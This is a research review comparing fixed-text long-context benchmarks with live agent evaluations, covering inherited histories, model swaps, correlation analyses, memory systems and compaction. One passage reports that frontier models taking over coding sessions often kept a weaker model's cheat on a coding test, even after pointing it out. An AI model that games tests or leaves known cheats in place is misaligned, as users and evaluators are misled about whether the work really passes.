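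During a spot check, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it. A model apparently treats a message as its own if it is labelled that way, and the label can affect its answers even when the words stay the same. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long factual answers, compared an ordinary conversation with a single prompt containing the same earlier turns. Models gave more factual answers to the single prompt than they did in the conversation or when given the question with no history. A recorded run pasted into one prompt may therefore affect a model differently from the same run presented as its own past turns.

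### Agents restarted from the same point

Agents also act on an environment outside the text, where their mistakes can persist. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or a wrong diagnosis as if it were correct, until their results agree with one another but are wrong. A researcher can isolate the effect of the history itself by saving an agent's environment partway through a task and restarting it with different histories.

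Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, did this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, that changed nothing in the simulated house. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The agent had the same number of actions left in each case. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when they made the insertion a quarter or half of the way through:

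| Turns inserted | Failed, at a quarter | Neutral, at a quarter | Failed, at half | Neutral, at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed turns lower scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral ones. This gap doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures, although one might expect it to if each mistake made another more likely. Most of the increase in lost points down the table comes from adding text of any kind.

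The effect would have looked far larger in an ordinary live benchmark. In unedited runs, Qwen3 8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no errors and 6.7% of the time when errors made up at least 40% of the text. Harder tasks cause more errors and more failures, so much of that gap may not come from reading the errors. However, three inserted failures are also a small amount of error compared with a history that is 40% errors. Wang and colleagues also deleted real failures from histories, which raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points for one deletion and 13.6 to 20.0 points for two. But deletion also shortens the text, and the one-deletion and two-deletion results come from different sets of runs.

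Deleting errors from an agent's history is safe only if they left no trace in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested errors that did leave a trace, at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over to finish the grid. With the original history, they got 50.1% of the next few unfinished entries right. This fell to 43.7% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised accuracy to 65.8%, while an uninformative note of the same length made no clear difference.

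Their second experiment recreates the failed warehouse transfer. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then kept or undid the change, and independently made the tool's reply report success or failure. The table shows how often the two models went on to complete the whole task:

| Tool's reply in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
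|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

When the reply correctly reported whether the change had gone through, the models did about equally well after success and failure. They scored 17 points lower after a false report of success than after a true report of failure. In tasks where the change had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of its runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

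The result in the first row is a serious problem for fixed-text tests. The model starts from the same history in both columns, but its success rate differs by 20 points because the databases differ. No question about the history alone could reveal that difference. Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatches deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents encounter them. The failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message didn't include one that data had changed. This difference in wording may explain some of the effect.

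### Histories from another model

In most of those runs, the model continued a history that another model had produced. The runs show that the content of a history matters, but not whether a model handles its own history differently from another model's. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *New Model, Old Habits*. They had agents work through series of related tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and swapped the model after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the series. They then compared the new model's results on the remaining tasks with its results when it had done the whole series itself.

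Models generally did better with a stronger model's history than with their own, and worse with a weaker model's. In web shopping, Qwen3.5 4B gained about 35 percentage points when it inherited the history of the 27-billion-parameter version. The direction of these effects stayed the same when Choi and colleagues kept only pairs of runs in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks.

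Copied habits seem to be part of the explanation. The small model typed short product searches when it continued from its own history, but wrote more detailed ones and mentioned the budget more often when it continued from the larger model's. The larger model checked less when it inherited the smaller one's history. Summarising the history weakened the copying, which helped strong models that took over from weak ones. But when the small model took over from a stronger one, summarising lowered its average score from 28.6% to 14.7%, perhaps because the summary left out useful details as well as good habits.

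Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the gap in the two models' abilities and the change after a swap. This probably overstates how regular the relationship is, because both quantities subtract the same baseline score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction. Matching earlier successes also doesn't make the two situations identical, since two agents can both complete a purchase correctly and still leave different histories. A clean test of the claim about a model's own actions would vary only which model produced the earlier steps. Choi and colleagues varied this without matching state or length. Wang and colleagues matched both, but varied the errors.

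Even so, the swaps are evidence against the idea that a model's own output is harmful in itself. A weak model's history hurts strong models too, and a strong model's history can be better for a model than having no history of its own. If the effect carries over to recorded-trajectory benchmarks, a log from a strong agent would overstate how well weak models perform, and a log from a weak agent would understate how well strong ones do. Either log would make models look more alike than they are when each works from its own output.

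Models can recognise an inherited mistake and still fail to correct it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models took over sessions in which a weaker model had done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the final code still contained the cheat. In many of these cases, the model had pointed out the cheat but kept it. If tested with a question about the log instead, those models would have got credit for knowing what was wrong.

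### Replayed and live runs

Reusing recordings is a cheaper way to predict a live result. *The Replay Gap* (2026) tested this for agents that switch models partway through a task. It predicted the result of each switch from a recording of the new model doing the whole task alone, then carried out the switch live. The method predicted failure for all three switches that succeeded and success for two that failed. Always predicting failure would have been right about two of these five cases. Five cases are very few, but the reason for the errors seems clear. After a switch, the new model has to work with files and a history that its solo run never contained.

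Replay matched live results much more closely in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), which compared scripted and live versions of six-turn conversations. Scores were generally close, and the live version scored significantly higher in only 4 of 12 comparisons, with no significant difference in the rest. Seeing the earlier conversation helped the translators only modestly, since the current message and a description of the situation usually gave them most of what they needed. A bad translation in the second turn therefore did little to make the fifth harder, whereas an agent that has saved the wrong file has to work with it from then on.

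## Do fixed-text scores predict how agents perform?

If the models that score highest on fixed texts also perform best as agents, those scores are useful for choosing a model, whatever the tests leave out. Few studies have checked this directly, and the main one covers only ten models.

### Needle scores and realistic documents

An earlier study, *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), examined this question for long documents, without agents. It tested 59 models on synthetic recall tasks and six more realistic kinds of work, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. For 35 of the models, it compared their rankings across tests using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

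| Test | Learning from many examples | Answers with citations | Re-ranking search results | Questions on long documents | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RULER, needle among similar keys | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| RULER, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

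Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks are poor predictors of real-world performance. That is harsh, since the average correlation of 0.68 isn't far below the 0.78 of the test they recommend instead. A better reason for caution is that most models in their plots scored close to either 100% or zero on the plain needle test, so it mostly showed whether a model worked at all at that length.

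The needle test can't distinguish between models that find every needle. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B both did so, but GPT-4o scored 50.0 on re-ranking and 44.3 on answers with citations, while Llama scored 14.0 and 2.9. A model with a low needle score could still do well on re-ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro found only 36.2% of the needles at that length but scored 59.7 on re-ranking, higher than GPT-4o.

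The 35 models ranged from small open ones to the best commercial ones of 2024. Across that range, scores on almost any two tests will correlate to some extent, because the strong models do better on both. Every task in HELMET also uses a fixed text, so these coefficients can't show whether any of the tests predicts how agents perform.

### Ten models with every tool at once

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made that comparison. They assembled General AgentBench from seven existing benchmarks:

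| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | BrowseComp, WebVoyager | 189 |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Verified, Terminal-Bench | 130 |
| Reasoning | MathHay | 75 |
| Tool use | Tau2-Bench, MCP-Bench | 102 |

Agent benchmarks usually supply only the tools their tasks need. In General AgentBench, the agent gets the tools for all four domains at once and has to work out which ones matter. Li and colleagues put the tool descriptions at close to 64,000 tokens (42,000 in a later experiment), and the history of a run can bring the total to nearly 128,000.

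Most models did worse with the shared tools than with only the relevant ones, typically losing 10% to 30% of their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% on reasoning. The length of the tool list doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Li and colleagues cut the list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, the model's tool-use score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%. Distraction is a likelier cause in some domains, since around 40% of calls on Tau2-Bench and 50% on WebVoyager went to tools from another domain. Such calls weren't always mistakes. In the search tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used specialised tools such as maps and paper databases in 50 of 189 runs, and a few models improved on search with the full set.

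General AgentBench's reasoning domain is an odd fit for an agent benchmark because it uses MathHay, a fixed-text test. MathHay hides documents in a long, noisy text and asks for a calculation based on them. It has no tools of its own, so General AgentBench just puts a long list of tools the model doesn't need before the text.

### When longer runs stop helping

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents do better if they work for longer. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the software sent another round of feedback that encouraged it to reconsider and try other approaches. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five models solved as their contexts grew:

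| Model | Coding, 64K | Coding, 96K | Coding, 128K | Tool use, 64K | Tool use, 96K | Tool use, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 13.9 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 45.9 | 47.1 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 16.9 | 48.3 | 46.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 48.9 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 36.2 | 47.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-Next | 8.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 38.3 | 35.8 |

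In coding, all five agents scored higher at 96,000 tokens than at 64,000, then their scores fell. Most of these changes were only a few tasks out of 130, but the drops in tool use were larger. Reasoning scores mostly stayed within a narrow range. Li and colleagues also followed ten reasoning questions individually, and the agents kept solving some, kept failing others, and switched between right and wrong answers on the rest.

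They use "context ceiling" for the point where more history stops helping, and place it at about 112,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B and 96,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in search. Despite the name, the amount of text may not be the only cause, because the design also pushes an agent to revise work it had considered finished, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one at any context length.

A follow-up experiment gives some support to this other explanation. Between 64,000 and 144,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score fell by 18.6 points with the ordinary history and by the same amount when summaries replaced older material. When a verifier guided the revisions, the score fell by 11.7 points. If the volume of text were the only problem, summaries should have helped, although they can also lose details the agent needs.

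Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one of several similar requests in a long conversation. None of the other four models scored above 41. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the largest drop in tool use between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. This is only one model, but its high MRCR score did not come with steadier tool use.

### The correlations

All ten models took three fixed-text benchmarks: MRCR, HELMET, and LongBench v2, which asks questions about long documents. Here are two of those scores beside two of the agent scores, with the two coding benchmarks averaged:

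| Model | HELMET | MRCR | Coding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.2 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.4 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6 | 79.1 | 38.7 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0 | 33.2 | 27.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.1 | 80.0 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 26.3 | 27.9 | 13.4 | 42.0 |
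| DeepSeek R1 | 36.9 | 39.2 | 11.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.9 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 38.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fixed-text scores correlate only weakly with agent performance. The highest coefficient they report is 0.71, between MRCR and reasoning, which they explain by noting that both tasks involve extracting information from a long text without using tools. Because both are fixed-text tests, this correlation provides little evidence about how agents perform.

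The paper describes the correlations for coding and tool use as minimal, but its correlation matrix only partly supports this. Coding correlates at just 0.17 with MRCR but at 0.66 with HELMET, which is nearly as high as the best result. The correlations for tool use range from 0.33 to 0.50.

Li and colleagues calculated these figures in an unusual way. For every pair of models, they computed the absolute difference between the two models' scores on each test, then correlated these differences rather than the scores themselves. Absolute differences don't show which model did better. GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both tests, by 43.6 points on MRCR and 28.0 on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 40.8 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on MRCR but 22.7 points lower on reasoning. The method counts both pairs as evidence that the tests agree, because each pair has a large gap on both tests.

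Counting pairs of models also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Ten models form 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, since each model appears in nine of them. With 45 independent observations, an ordinary correlation above about 0.29 would be significant at the 5% level, but with ten it has to exceed about 0.63.

Ordinary correlations, calculated from the printed scores with equal weight for the benchmarks within each domain, look quite different:

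| | Search | Coding | Reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| HELMET | 0.71 | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| MRCR | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.16 |

HELMET scores predict agents' performance on search and coding fairly well, but none of the benchmarks predicts performance on reasoning. Only HELMET's two highest correlations exceed 0.63, the threshold for statistical significance, and with twelve correlations tested, one could easily pass by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.17 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong.

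The correlation between MRCR and reasoning depends heavily on one or two models. Removing GPT-5 changes it from 0.18 to −0.61. With only the relevant tools loaded, the correlation across all ten models is 0.80. Much of the difference between 0.18 and 0.80 comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the best MRCR score but did very poorly on reasoning when the shared tools were present. The published 0.71 may come from the scores without the shared tools, because the pairwise method gives only 0.39 when they are included.

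These data don't show whether fixed-text scores predict agent performance, but they suggest that the answer depends on the fixed-text test. The two Claude models were the best at coding, and they ranked in the weaker half on MRCR but near the top on HELMET.

### How noise hides a relationship

A weak correlation can also come from imprecise tests. Seven of the ten models scored between 32% and 42% on reasoning. With 75 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly six points, so the order of those seven is largely due to chance, and no other test could reliably predict it.

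Saturated tests have the same problem. If every model scores between 97% and 100%, most of the remaining differences are noise. The standard correction is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences. If it were 0.3 for a needle test near its ceiling and 0.8 for an agent benchmark, a true correlation of 0.9 would show up as 0.44. We should therefore expect a low correlation with a saturated test even if retrieval mattered a great deal to agents. A low correlation still means that the test is no use for choosing between those models.

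LongBench v2 scores ranged only from 48 to 65, which may have lowered the benchmark's correlations. A narrow range does little to explain MRCR's low correlations in General AgentBench, where its scores ranged from 28 to 80.

### Evidence from training

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by varying one model's long-context ability and measuring how its other scores change. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025) compares models with the same architecture and fine-tuning data but different amounts of long-context pretraining. Versions of Llama 3 8B with better long-context ability tended to reason better after fine-tuning, and models with longer context windows did better on the mathematics tests MATH500 and AIME. The problems in those tests are short, and the long text is the model's own reasoning. The result therefore gives a little evidence about contexts that grow from a model's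 own output, but nothing outside the text changes as the model works.

*TrajLong* is more direct evidence because it measures agents. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30 billion tokens of general text and 10 billion tokens of long-context questions made from agent logs. They made separate versions for retrieval, combining evidence from several places, and state tracking, then gave each version the same fine-tuning as an agent. All three scored higher on all 12 agent benchmarks than a model that had only the fine-tuning.

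The retrieval version's success is some evidence against a strict reading of the computation claim, since practice at finding things in a fixed text seems to have made the model a better agent. But the comparison model also wasn't trained on the 30 billion tokens of general text, which included a good deal of code. A fairer comparison used a model given the same amount of training on raw agent logs. The version trained on all three kinds of question still did better than that model, so turning the logs into questions had a benefit beyond training on the logs themselves.

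Training on retrieval could improve an agent even if retrieval scores were weak predictors of which of two unrelated models was better. *TrajLong* also reports some correlations, but they rest on very few cases. Across four training settings, gains on RULER's multi-key task ranked the models in the same order as gains on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search benchmark. Two unrelated rankings of four things match perfectly one time in 24. In a similar comparison of a handful of variants, MRCR scores correlated at 0.72 with BrowseComp scores and negatively with coding scores.

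### One general ability

If a large study found a strong correlation between fixed-text and agent scores, the simplest explanation might be general ability rather than anything specific to long contexts. Larger models with better training tend to be better at most things, so their scores on nearly any two tests rise together. Statisticians call the shared part of the scores a general factor.

HELMET's results fit this pattern. A single factor can account for about 78% of the variation in how the models rank, given the correlations between its seven categories. The exception is learning from many examples, which correlates with the other categories at only 0.34 to 0.61. A general factor may also explain the correlations between LEAPS's tasks.

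A partial correlation shows what remains once the general factor is taken out. If r is the correlation between the fixed-text and agent scores, and a and b are the correlations of each with general ability, then:

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

HELMET's figure for coding is r = 0.72. If both scores correlate with general ability at 0.85 (a = b = 0.85), then ab is also 0.72 and the partial correlation is zero. HELMET would still predict which model codes better, but so would any other good measure of general ability, even one without long texts. Nobody has measured a and b for these ten models, so this is only a possibility.

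For someone choosing a model, the distinction may not matter. A single pass through General AgentBench cost an estimated $2,772 in tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $3,569 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a cheap test that ranks models correctly is valuable regardless of why it works. *PACE* (2026) makes this case for agent benchmarks in general. SWE-Bench, for example, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests measure all of these skills. A well-chosen set of questions from those tests could then substitute for the agent benchmark. If that works, it supports using fixed tests as predictors, but the questions needn't involve long texts.

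If a fixed-text score predicts agent performance only because it reflects general ability, the prediction is not evidence that the test measures state tracking. The score would also stop predicting agent performance if a developer raised it without improving general ability, for instance by training on tasks similar to needle-in-a-haystack tests.

### What a convincing study would control for

The most important control is to test models on short versions of the same tasks. On LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched GPT-5.2 in the smallest environments but fell far behind it in the largest. A fixed-text score is informative about long contexts if it can predict this gap. A researcher could test this by measuring how much each model's score drops from short to long versions of a fixed text and from small to large versions of an agent's environment, then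 correlating the two drops. This would take several runs per task, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score.

The fixed texts should also come in matched versions, as StateBench's do, so that a retrieval score and a computation score differ only in the kind of answer required. If the computation claim is right, the computation score should add information that the retrieval score doesn't have. To test this with agents, the study would need tasks that an agent fails when it loses track of the state, and many of LOCA-bench's tasks aren't like that. All the agents should also use the same scaffold.

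A study needs about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level, and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. General AgentBench tests ten models, two from each of five developers. Models from the same developer share data and training methods, so they aren't fully independent. The two Claude models, for example, have similar results in the table above. A good study would fit its prediction on models from some developers and check it on models from the others.

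### Which scores developers publish

Published results can't easily supply this, because developers choose different tests. Yen and colleagues listed the long-context evaluations that developers used for eight model families from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Developers used synthetic tests, such as needle-in-a-haystack, for all eight, and the list shows only synthetic tests for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.

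The choices had become somewhat more varied by September 2025, when Mai and Attia compiled a similar list in *HELM Long Context*. Amazon reported results from needle and summarisation tests for Nova Pro and Nova Lite, but no long-context results for Nova Premier, which accepts a million tokens. Google reported MRCR results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. To get comparable scores, Mai and Attia ran ten models themselves on five tasks: two from RULER with questions about short passages, two about novels, and MRCR. None of the five requires a model to work out a state that changes.

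*TrajLong*, an October 2026 paper from Tencent, reports scores on six long-context benchmarks, including MRCR and GraphWalks, and on 12 agent benchmarks. These are the two kinds of score a larger study would need to compare, but Tencent's researchers trained only variants of two Qwen3 base models.

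## Can an agent look up the state instead of tracking it?

Most software that agents work with already tracks the state. In the warehouse example, one query to the database returns the true stock of 33 units. A repository holds the latest version of every file. In LEAPS, models must reconstruct changed lines of code from a long series of commits, but a programming agent would just open the file. They also can't use code, which working agents use constantly.

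If agents can usually look up the state, they mainly need to know where it is and how to read it. That is closer to retrieval, which fixed-context benchmarks test. But this objection depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that something outside the context stores the current state, that reading it takes few resources, and that the agent knows it should look.

### Who keeps the record

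Reading the current state is much easier than working it out from a log. The model that scored 87% on Guo and Guo's permission logs of 1,024 events scored 99% when it instead read a list of the current permissions, which was about a twentieth as many tokens as the log. Guo and Guo prove that the last event to take effect for each item is enough to answer every question exactly. In their benchmark, those events fill at most 72 lines, however long the log is.

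Something has to keep that list up to date, and a model can do this badly. Qwen2.5 14B rewrote its own list every 16 events, and after 256 events its answers were no better than chance. Its final lists used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed, but it dropped permissions that seemed inactive, and only 8 of 80 final lists mentioned the permission in question.

The same model made one mistake in 35,744 lines when it only had to read a single line and state what that line changed. Guo and Guo therefore had a model read each line and a fixed program update the state. Accuracy at 256 events was 80% to 89%, depending on which model answered the questions. When two of the models received the same updates but had to apply them themselves, accuracy fell to 58% and 59%. The paper treats memory as filtering, a signal-processing term for keeping a running estimate as observations arrive, with a limit on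 how much information passes from one step to the next.

This supports the objection as long as code does the tracking. A company's access-control system already tracks permissions. But an agent that learns about permissions from chat messages has no such system unless somebody builds one. The builder must know in advance what to track and which rules apply.

A stored state can also preserve mistakes. Guo and Guo simulated a reader that misses 10% of the events about a permission and reverses 5%. With sources of equal rank, the final answer was wrong about 14% of the time whether there were 3 events or 33, because each new event overwrites the previous one. They then gave the sources three ranks and had the reader misjudge the rank of 6% of events. If the reader mistakes a junior source for a senior one, that source's withdrawal can overrule a valid grant, and no later junior event can correct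 the error. With 32 junior events after the deciding one, the answer was wrong 70% of the time.

### Searching a complete log

Keeping the whole history is simpler than keeping the state, because nobody has to decide what to track. GrepMem, which Yang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, saves every message and tool result in a plain text file that the model can search for text patterns after the first compaction. The memory systems that did worse than plain reading on AgentLongBench fetched five pieces of text per question, whereas a model with GrepMem can search repeatedly.

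GrepMem answered more than 95% of ContextBench's questions correctly, on streams of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens. Hiding old tool results, another way to free up space, worked little better than summaries, with 20.7% on stored values and 6.6% on log entries. MemGPT, an older design that also lets the model search its message history, got 99.9% on stored values but only 50.0% on log entries. Some of the log questions require counting the entries that meet a condition. GrepMem's search tool can return a count of matching lines, so a program can do the computation for those questions.

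The gains were much smaller on other tests. On AMA-Bench's recorded agent runs, the log made no clear difference to accuracy, and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries alone. When the model had to research three questions in one session, GrepMem scored 46.9% and summaries alone scored 38.1%. Part of that 8.8-point lead comes from training each system separately, which raised GrepMem's score from 40.9% but lowered the score for summaries alone from 45.2%. The trained GrepMem is only 1.7 points ahead of the untrained summary system, which is within the margin of error.

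A search also finds only what the agent thinks to search for. In a test reported in *LMEB* (2026), an agent wrote its own text searches over LoCoMo's chat histories. It ranked the relevant remarks better than a system that searches by meaning, though it used a much larger model. Its ranking score was 75.9 out of 100 for questions that depend on one remark and 58.5 for those that depend on several.

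### One method on fixed and live tests

Scroll, which Lin and colleagues released in August 2026, also keeps a complete log, but the model works on it by writing Python. Tool results go into variables that persist between calls, and only what the code prints enters the context. When older material leaves the context, a short index remains to show where it is in the log. In one BEAM conversation, a user said they had added 14 tasks for a period of work and later gave the total as 17. The model's code retrieved that session and listed the user's messages in order, which showed that 17 was the later figure.

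Lin and colleagues ran Scroll on both fixed and live tests. It scored 1.6 points below the best published system on LongMemEval, 5.1 above the best on BEAM and 37.4 above the best on LOCA-bench's largest environments. These comparisons make the method look most valuable in live work, but the other systems used different models. On LOCA-bench, Lin and colleagues also compared four agents that all used Qwen3.8-Max:

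| How the agent managed its context | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised its history | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Searched its older history | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Called its tools from code | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll | 89.3% | 86.7% |

At 256,000 tokens, Scroll completed one more task out of 75 than the ordinary code-writing agent. Both scored about 20 points higher than the agents that summarised or searched their history. Almost all of the gain on the live test therefore seems to come from handling tool results in code, and very little from the complete log. Handling tool results in code had also helped the older models on LOCA-bench.

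On BEAM, the log is essential. Scroll's score fell from 73.1 to 19.9 when Lin and colleagues replaced the original messages with summaries. Replacing the persistent Python session with ordinary search tools lowered it by only 7.3 points. The contrast with LOCA-bench makes sense because BEAM's conversations exist only in the history, while LOCA-bench's courses and products stay in the mock services, where an agent can fetch them again. A test on a fixed history can therefore exaggerate how much a complete log would help an agent whose environment keeps the data.

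### When only the context holds the state

Some of what an agent knows isn't stored in any database, such as which leads it has ruled out and what it suspects but hasn't confirmed. Compaction can lose or change this information, and *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the task then fails. It uses only tasks that a fixed agent, the executor, solved in all three of its runs. The 200 tasks are 79 web searches from BrowseComp, 96 coding tasks from SWE-bench and 25 office tasks from an internal collection.

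For each task, one successful run was cut a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Each of 12 models then compressed the history up to that point to about 10% of its length. The same executor continued from each summary, starting with the environment as it was at the cut and taking no more actions than the original run had left.

The executor completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. It completed the most (68.5%) with summaries written by Claude Opus 5 and the fewest (46.0%) with those written by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro.

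The whole loss can't be attributed to the summaries, because the limit on actions was also tight and Chen and colleagues don't report runs that kept the full history under the same limit. When the executor started coding tasks from scratch with three quarters of the original number of actions, it solved only 48.5% of them, although it had solved each one in all three earlier attempts. The compression is also harsher than most agents would face. The average coding run was 8,800 tokens long, and a current model can hold many times that.

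Chen and colleagues also tested the look-it-up objection directly by withholding the summary. The table shows how often the executor finished the task:

| What the executor had | Coding, cut at 25% | Coding, 50% | Coding, 75% | Search, 25% | Search, 50% | Search, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched repository, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% | – | – | – |
| Environment at the cut, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
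| Environment at the cut, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

At the latest cut, the executor finished 71.9% of the coding tasks with no record of how the repository had reached its current state. It finished 15.6% when given the same number of actions and an untouched repository. The edited files preserved much of the agent's progress, which is consistent with the objection. A web search leaves no such trace, and without a summary the executor finished only 7.4% of the searches from the latest cut. Each percentage covers only about 30 tasks, so chance could easily explain why summaries seemed to hurt at the earliest coding cut.

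A coding agent can lose its progress until it has written it to a file. In one task, the agent had found the function it needed to fix a bug but hadn't edited anything. Four summaries left out the function's name, and the executor failed with all four. Finding the function again could take four of its eight remaining actions.

### Doubts that turn into conclusions

A summary can also keep every fact but misrepresent what the agent concluded from them. One search task asked about a school with a Latin name that opened in the 1990s when a girls' school and a boys' school merged. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits the merger. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and the original agent kept looking until it found Veritas College in South Africa.

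One summary of this run had the heading "Answer Identified", and the executor submitted the wrong school after two actions. Other summaries recorded the doubt about the name, but in most of those runs the executor settled on another school that didn't fit either. Only two of the 12 summaries led to the right answer, and one of those did so because the executor came across a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

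The opposite mistake wastes actions. In a search for a clinical trial, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue, noticed that it had eight authors when the question required seven, and moved on. All 12 summaries recorded that the article had eight authors, but eight summaries still presented it as a possible answer. In five of those eight cases, the executor used up all 39 of its remaining actions. It succeeded with all four summaries that did not present the article as a possible answer. All 12 summaries would have received full marks on a retrieval question about the number of authors.

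The frequency of such distortions is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the 12 models tested, compared the summaries from failed runs with the original histories. It found that summaries presented an open question as settled in 46.0% of the runs that used up their actions and 56.7% of those that failed sooner, usually with a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues give no matching figures for successful runs, so these percentages don't show how often the distortion caused the failure. More than 90% of the failed runs used up their actions, which suggests that lost time was a bigger problem than false confidence under these limits.

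Compaction sometimes helped. The longest search history covered 145 rounds of mostly useless results, and the original agent needed 49 more actions to finish. With 11 of the 12 summaries of that history, the executor usually succeeded, typically in about 14 actions. One summary identified the right article among results that the agent had seen but never opened.

### Knowing when to look

Even when a database holds the answer, an agent has to decide to consult it. If a tool reports that a transfer succeeded, nothing in the context gives the agent a reason to check. The agent could query the stock before every decision, which adds little overhead for a single number. But an agent that relies on 50 facts and rechecks them all before each of 200 actions would make 10,000 extra calls.

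Lin and colleagues describe an agent that did look for evidence against its answer. It had to answer a BEAM question about whether someone called Pamela had ever helped coordinate vendors at the user's events. The agent searched for remarks that Pamela had helped, then for remarks that denied it, and found that the user had corrected an earlier claim. Before answering, it searched for anything later that reversed the correction. Lin and colleagues say that successful runs made a check of this kind and failed ones never did. However, the agent was already looking for a conflict at its first step, and its instructions covered facts that change. An agent in the middle of ordinary work often gets no hint that a fact may have changed.

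A scaffold can supply the hint. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds one to Claude Code for long programming jobs. The agent keeps records of its current hypothesis, its findings and decisions, failed approaches, and which parts of the project depend on one another. Before the agent changes how a function is called or deletes a source file, the scaffold searches for other code, tests and documentation that the change may affect. If the agent keeps rereading the same file or shows other signs of being stuck, a separate session checks the full record for anything the agent has overlooked.

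The model was Claude Sonnet 5 throughout, so the scaffold accounts for any real difference:

| Test | Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Series of code reorganisations completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench | Checks on related code and documentation passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | Average reward on five tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
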